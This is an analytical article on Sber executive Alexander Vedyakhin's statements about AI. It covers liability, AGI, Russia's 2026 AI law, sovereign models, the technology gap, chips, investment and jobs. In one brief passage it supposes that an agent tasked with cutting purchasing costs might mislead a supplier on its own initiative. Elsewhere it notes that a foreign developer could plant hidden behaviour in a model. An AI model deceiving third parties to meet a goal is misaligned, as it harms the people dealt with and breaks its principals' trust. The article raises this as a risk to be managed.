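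Vedyakhin accepts that people should make the decisions in fields where errors have serious consequences, and his main examples are healthcare and complex manufacturing. In July he said that a doctor has to understand the reasoning behind a diagnosis and can't trust an algorithm blindly. He repeated the point at the Eastern Economic Forum in September, saying that AI remained a support tool in such fields for now, according to В городе N.

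He sees this as a stage, though. In July he described the real challenge of the coming years as moving from AI that helps with a decision to AI that "makes the decision and answers for the result", in the very fields where mistakes are expensive. An AI system can't legally answer for anything, since it has no money and nobody can sue it. The ethics code he promotes also forbids handing responsibility to one. He may have meant that the supplier would answer for the result, but the missing rules would have to settle that.

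### Human-level AI and loss of control

Vedyakhin came closest to discussing loss of control of AI in a July 2026 interview with the Chinese outlet GeekPark. According to the AI Alliance, he said that models currently "lack the ability to set their own goals", so the task was to build practical AI rather than race for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Searches in Russian for his views on AGI and on AI as a threat to humanity found no statement about extinction, but that doesn't show what he thinks about it.

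His remark about goals is only partly reassuring. People give today's agents their tasks, but an agent chooses many of the steps itself. If a company tells an agent to cut purchasing costs, the agent might mislead a supplier even though nobody set it that goal. The risk grows with the number of steps an agent can take before a person checks them. At the same conference, the Russian stand exhibited GigaAgent, which the Alliance called a "self-developing agent".

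He says agents should have a record of reliability on routine tasks before they are used in critical infrastructure. This is sensible, but establishing that record takes a lot of evidence. If an agent completes n tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 3,000 clean tasks, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean tasks, and even then the result would only hold for similar tasks. Good decisions matter most on a power grid during emergencies, which routine tasks don't test.

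### Regulation and the 2026 law

In December 2024 Vedyakhin was mainly worried about too much regulation. He told Reuters that it was making China, and especially Europe, lose their advantage in AI. "As soon as bans appear, we may start losing the AI race," he said in the interview, which the Ghanaian Times reprinted as *Russia will boost AI clout despite West's sanctions*. China was a poor example, because within two months the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled world markets with a cheap and capable model, and Vedyakhin was praising it.

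By July 2026 he was complaining about missing rules. The two positions are compatible, because a bank can reasonably oppose bans that stop it from trying something and still want liability rules that establish who pays if the attempt goes wrong.

Russia's AI law is closer to what Vedyakhin wanted in 2024 than to what he wanted in 2026. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July. It has only 13 articles and ties its main obligations to large foundation models, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026). Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the bill contained no restrictions or bans and called it a framework for later regulation, according to *Григоренко объяснил, зачем в России принимают закон об ИИ* (Вести, 2026).

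The government removed mandatory labelling of AI content from an earlier, stricter draft and left responsibility for the results of AI systems to later acts, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). So the law postponed the question of liability, which Vedyakhin called the main barrier less than two weeks after the Duma's vote. The AI Alliance reported that he praised the industry's part in the drafting for bringing "best business practices" into public policy, but his remarks there didn't cover liability. Businesses may have preferred no liability rule to a strict one.

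### The "nuclear club"

In his best-known statement about AI, Vedyakhin told Reuters in November 2025 that "AI is like a nuclear project" and that a new "nuclear club" of countries with their own large language models was forming. *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (Bryanski), the first version of the story, paraphrased him as comparing AI's influence to that of nuclear weapons. The later version, *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss* (Fabrichnaya and Bryanski, 2025), changed this to "nuclear technology". His own words fit either reading, so it would be wrong to quote him as calling AI a weapon.

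He counted seven countries in the club, including Russia, and said joining now would be "extremely costly, almost impossible". The number depends on the definition. Reuters put it at ten in its December 2024 report, and in May 2026 Vladimir Putin said only three countries could develop their own models.

The comparison holds for inputs, since both technologies need rare specialists and materials that other governments can withhold, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips. It fits the finished product poorly, because a developer can publish a language model for anyone to download, and a country outside the club can then run it on its own servers. Sber itself has published some of its models.

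Vedyakhin said Russia needed at least two or three original models, not "retrained foreign models", for public services, healthcare and education. He said that only Russian models should handle state data and that uploading confidential information to a foreign one was "simply prohibited".

His case combines several different risks:

- Data can leave the country if officials use a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. A foreign model on a Russian server avoids this.
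- A supplier can cut off an online service. It can't withdraw a model that Russia has already downloaded, although it can stop publishing new versions.
- A foreign developer could build in biases or hidden behaviour that are hard to find. This is the best argument for original models, and it applies wherever the model runs.

The 2026 law partly adopts the same approach. A "sovereign" model must be developed entirely by a Russian company and run on infrastructure in Russia, while a "national" model may include open-source components if the key development is Russian. Under the text www1.ru described in June, only these models could receive state support or operate in critical infrastructure. Sber, one of Russia's two main developers, stands to gain a market closed to foreign competitors.

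In July 2026 Vedyakhin said that Alliance members had built their models "from the very beginning" as a sovereign stack, with everything from chips to software independent of external suppliers. The article, the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026), lists T-Bank's open models T-Lite and T-Pro as evidence that the Russian industry is mature. But T-Bank built released versions of both on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the standard Vedyakhin set in 2025, these versions are retrained foreign models. They may still be very useful, which weakens the case for insisting on original models.

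By contrast, the Ведомости column *Интеллект на службе* (2026) argued that Russia would benefit more from adopting AI than from racing to develop it.

### Models that "align with your values"

In June 2026 Vedyakhin offered Russian help to countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania that want sovereign AI but can't afford to develop it. He told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*, that such a model would at first be slower and "not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek", but that "it will align with your values".

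In this sense, alignment means adapting a model to local content and norms. A developer can train the model on more texts in the local language, have local people rate its answers, and block topics the customer considers unacceptable. In AI safety research, however, "alignment" usually means getting a model to reliably do what its developers intend. A chatbot could respect local customs on religion and family and still invent a law when a user asks for legal advice. A model could also follow its developers' intentions while promoting values many of its users reject.

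The demand he describes is probably real, since models trained mainly on English texts can be weak in other languages and unreliable on local institutions. It is less clear whose values a national model would reflect. The customer is usually a government, and GigaChat is a discouraging precedent. Russian chatbots can't discuss the war, LGBT rights or criticism of Putin, and Sber's separate censorship model is so strict that it makes GigaChat "simply unusable", according to Mironenko in *How Russia is losing the AI race*, an article from the independent Russian outlet The Bell.

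The offer is also hard to reconcile with his "nuclear club" comparison. If Russia can't trust its hospitals and schools to a retrained foreign model, Sber's foreign customers have the same reason not to trust theirs to a retrained Russian one. Having a second possible supplier would help them somewhat, but they would still depend on a foreign company for new versions.

### How far behind is Russia?

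Vedyakhin said in December 2024 that Russia trailed the United States and China by six to nine months. He gave the same figure in June 2025, but only for "certain indicators", according to RT's *Russia holds strong position in global AI race* (2025). He gave it again in November 2025.

A lag in months usually means how long ago a leading developer released a model as good as the follower's current one. Vedyakhin's comparisons imply very different lags. In November 2025 he said that the new GigaChat Ultra Preview was on par with "ChatGPT 5.0", which OpenAI had released three months earlier. He compared GigaChat 2 MAX, from March 2025, to "ChatGPT 4.0". That lag was two years if he meant the original GPT-4, or ten months if he meant the later GPT-4o. These are Sber's assessments of its own products, and a model can match another on one set of tests but be much worse at other work.

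Sber compared GigaChat MAX with DeepSeek's models in early 2025. DeepSeek was better at scientific tasks, while GigaChat was equal or better in banking, Vedyakhin told Bryanski in *Russia's Sberbank plans joint AI research with China as DeepSeek leaps forward*. A bank is well placed to make its model good at banking, so the scientific result is better evidence of general ability.

Critics say the gap is larger. Valery Babushkin, who wrote a book on designing machine learning systems, told The Bell that Russia was already "about a generation and a half" behind and that high interest rates would make this worse. The industry's own leaders have become gloomier too. In September 2026 Herman Gref said that developing AI in Russia was very difficult under current conditions, and Alexander Krainov of Yandex agreed, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли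 от Китая и США* (2026). Krainov expected unequal access to computing power to widen the gap. Companies seeking state support have a reason to stress their difficulties, but a stronger one to tell customers that their models are good.

Vedyakhin had said much the same about computing in November 2025, when he expected Russia's disadvantage to grow but hoped that skilled programmers and mathematicians would make up for it. Russia has lost many such people since 2022. Vedyakhin said in 2024 that some were returning, while The Bell's sources described language-model developers leaving Yandex for jobs abroad, including at OpenAI.

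In February 2025 Vedyakhin said that Sber planned joint research with Chinese scientists, but he did not name any partners. In July 2026 an interviewer asked him what would happen if China restricted access to its best models. He thought that access might become "more regulated" but that China would not cut Russia off completely.

### Chips and the size of models

Western sanctions restrict exports of advanced chips to Russia. Vedyakhin acknowledged in 2024 that they had limited the country's ability to add computing power. Developers can still get some chips through third countries, but the extra logistics raise the price of processors that already cost $30,000–40,000 each, according to The Bell. Developers also can't easily rent computing power, because Western providers have left the Russian market.

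In May 2026 Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat. Vedyakhin pointed out that any such change is difficult because the industry has standardised on CUDA, the software for programming chips from the American company Nvidia. Engineers moving to other chips have to replace code written for CUDA and then make the new version run fast enough. He exaggerated when he said that all existing language models work with CUDA, because Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. But Google spent years developing those chips and their software, so the example supports his view that switching is hard.

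In the same June interview, he said the industry had "reached a saturation point" in the number of parameters, the internal values a model learns in training. He thought the next step was to compress models, because users needed solutions at a reasonable cost. A credit-scoring model, for example, doesn't need to handle rare dialects or quote poetry.

He is right about credit scoring. A narrow task rarely needs a huge model, and a smaller one is cheaper to run. It is also true that adding parameters is not always the best use of computing power. The work of training a standard language model is roughly:

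number of operations = 6 × parameters × tokens (the pieces of text it learns from)

With a fixed computing budget, a developer who doubles a model's parameters has to halve its training text, and the bigger model may turn out worse. Training text is also running short. *Sber says AI shift is moving towards autonomous agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sergey Markov, Sber's director for AI technology development, said in July 2026 that computing budgets were growing faster than the supply of digitised data, and suggested designs that could replace very large single models.

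This doesn't show that size has stopped mattering for difficult, general work. A company with fewer chips reaches its limit earlier, so "saturation" may describe Sber's budget better than the technology. Compression also tends to start from a large model. One method trains a small model on a large model's answers, and another stores each parameter less precisely. Storing a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of T-Pro, at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 shrinks it from 64 gigabytes to 16, usually with some loss of quality. It still has 32 billion parameters, more than Vedyakhin's remark that users "don't need billions of parameters" suggests.

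### The warning about overspending

Vedyakhin has doubted the value of very large data centres since at least February 2025, when he said DeepSeek's success raised questions about "extreme investments" such as the American Stargate project. That November he warned that heavy spending on AI infrastructure might never pay off, because technology changes so fast and the systems use so much energy. He said Russia was immune to an "AI bubble" because its investment was not excessive.

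The first part is a reasonable warning. Chips lose value quickly when better ones appear, and a cheaper training method can leave a company with capacity it doesn't need. But DeepSeek is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a developer with a more efficient method can still use more chips.

His claim of immunity is harder to accept for Sber. At the same AI Journey conference, Gref announced that the bank would spend 350 billion rubles on AI in 2026 alone, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). Nearly all of it was for generative AI, which Gref later said did not yet pay for itself. The sum is small beside American budgets, but it equals about a fifth of Sberbank's 2025 profit and would still be an overinvestment if the returns didn't come.

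### Productivity and jobs

In June 2026 Vedyakhin estimated that AI could raise productivity by 11% to 22% in some sectors of the Russian economy and move workers into others, such as construction. With gains of that size, a company could produce the same output in about 10% to 18% fewer working hours, but it might keep all its staff if lower costs brought in more customers.

He has said less about what happens to the people who have to change jobs. When RT asked him in 2025 about job losses, he compared developing AI to raising a child, whom humanity has a duty to guide in a good direction. This didn't answer the question. An office worker can't become a builder without training, and the new job may be in another city or pay less.

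In November 2025, Gref said Sberbank would lay off 20% of its employees by the end of the year, after AI systems had identified "inefficient" workers, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025* (2025). The bank was using AI to choose whom to dismiss, not to replace them, and Vedyakhin's forecast of workers moving between sectors doesn't cover that use.

Construction is a fair example of work that AI will be slow to take over. Vedyakhin said he was tired of seeing dancing robots at AI events and had asked his staff to develop one that lays tiles. The robot was being tested in June, but it worked well only on a perfectly even surface, which people had to prepare first.
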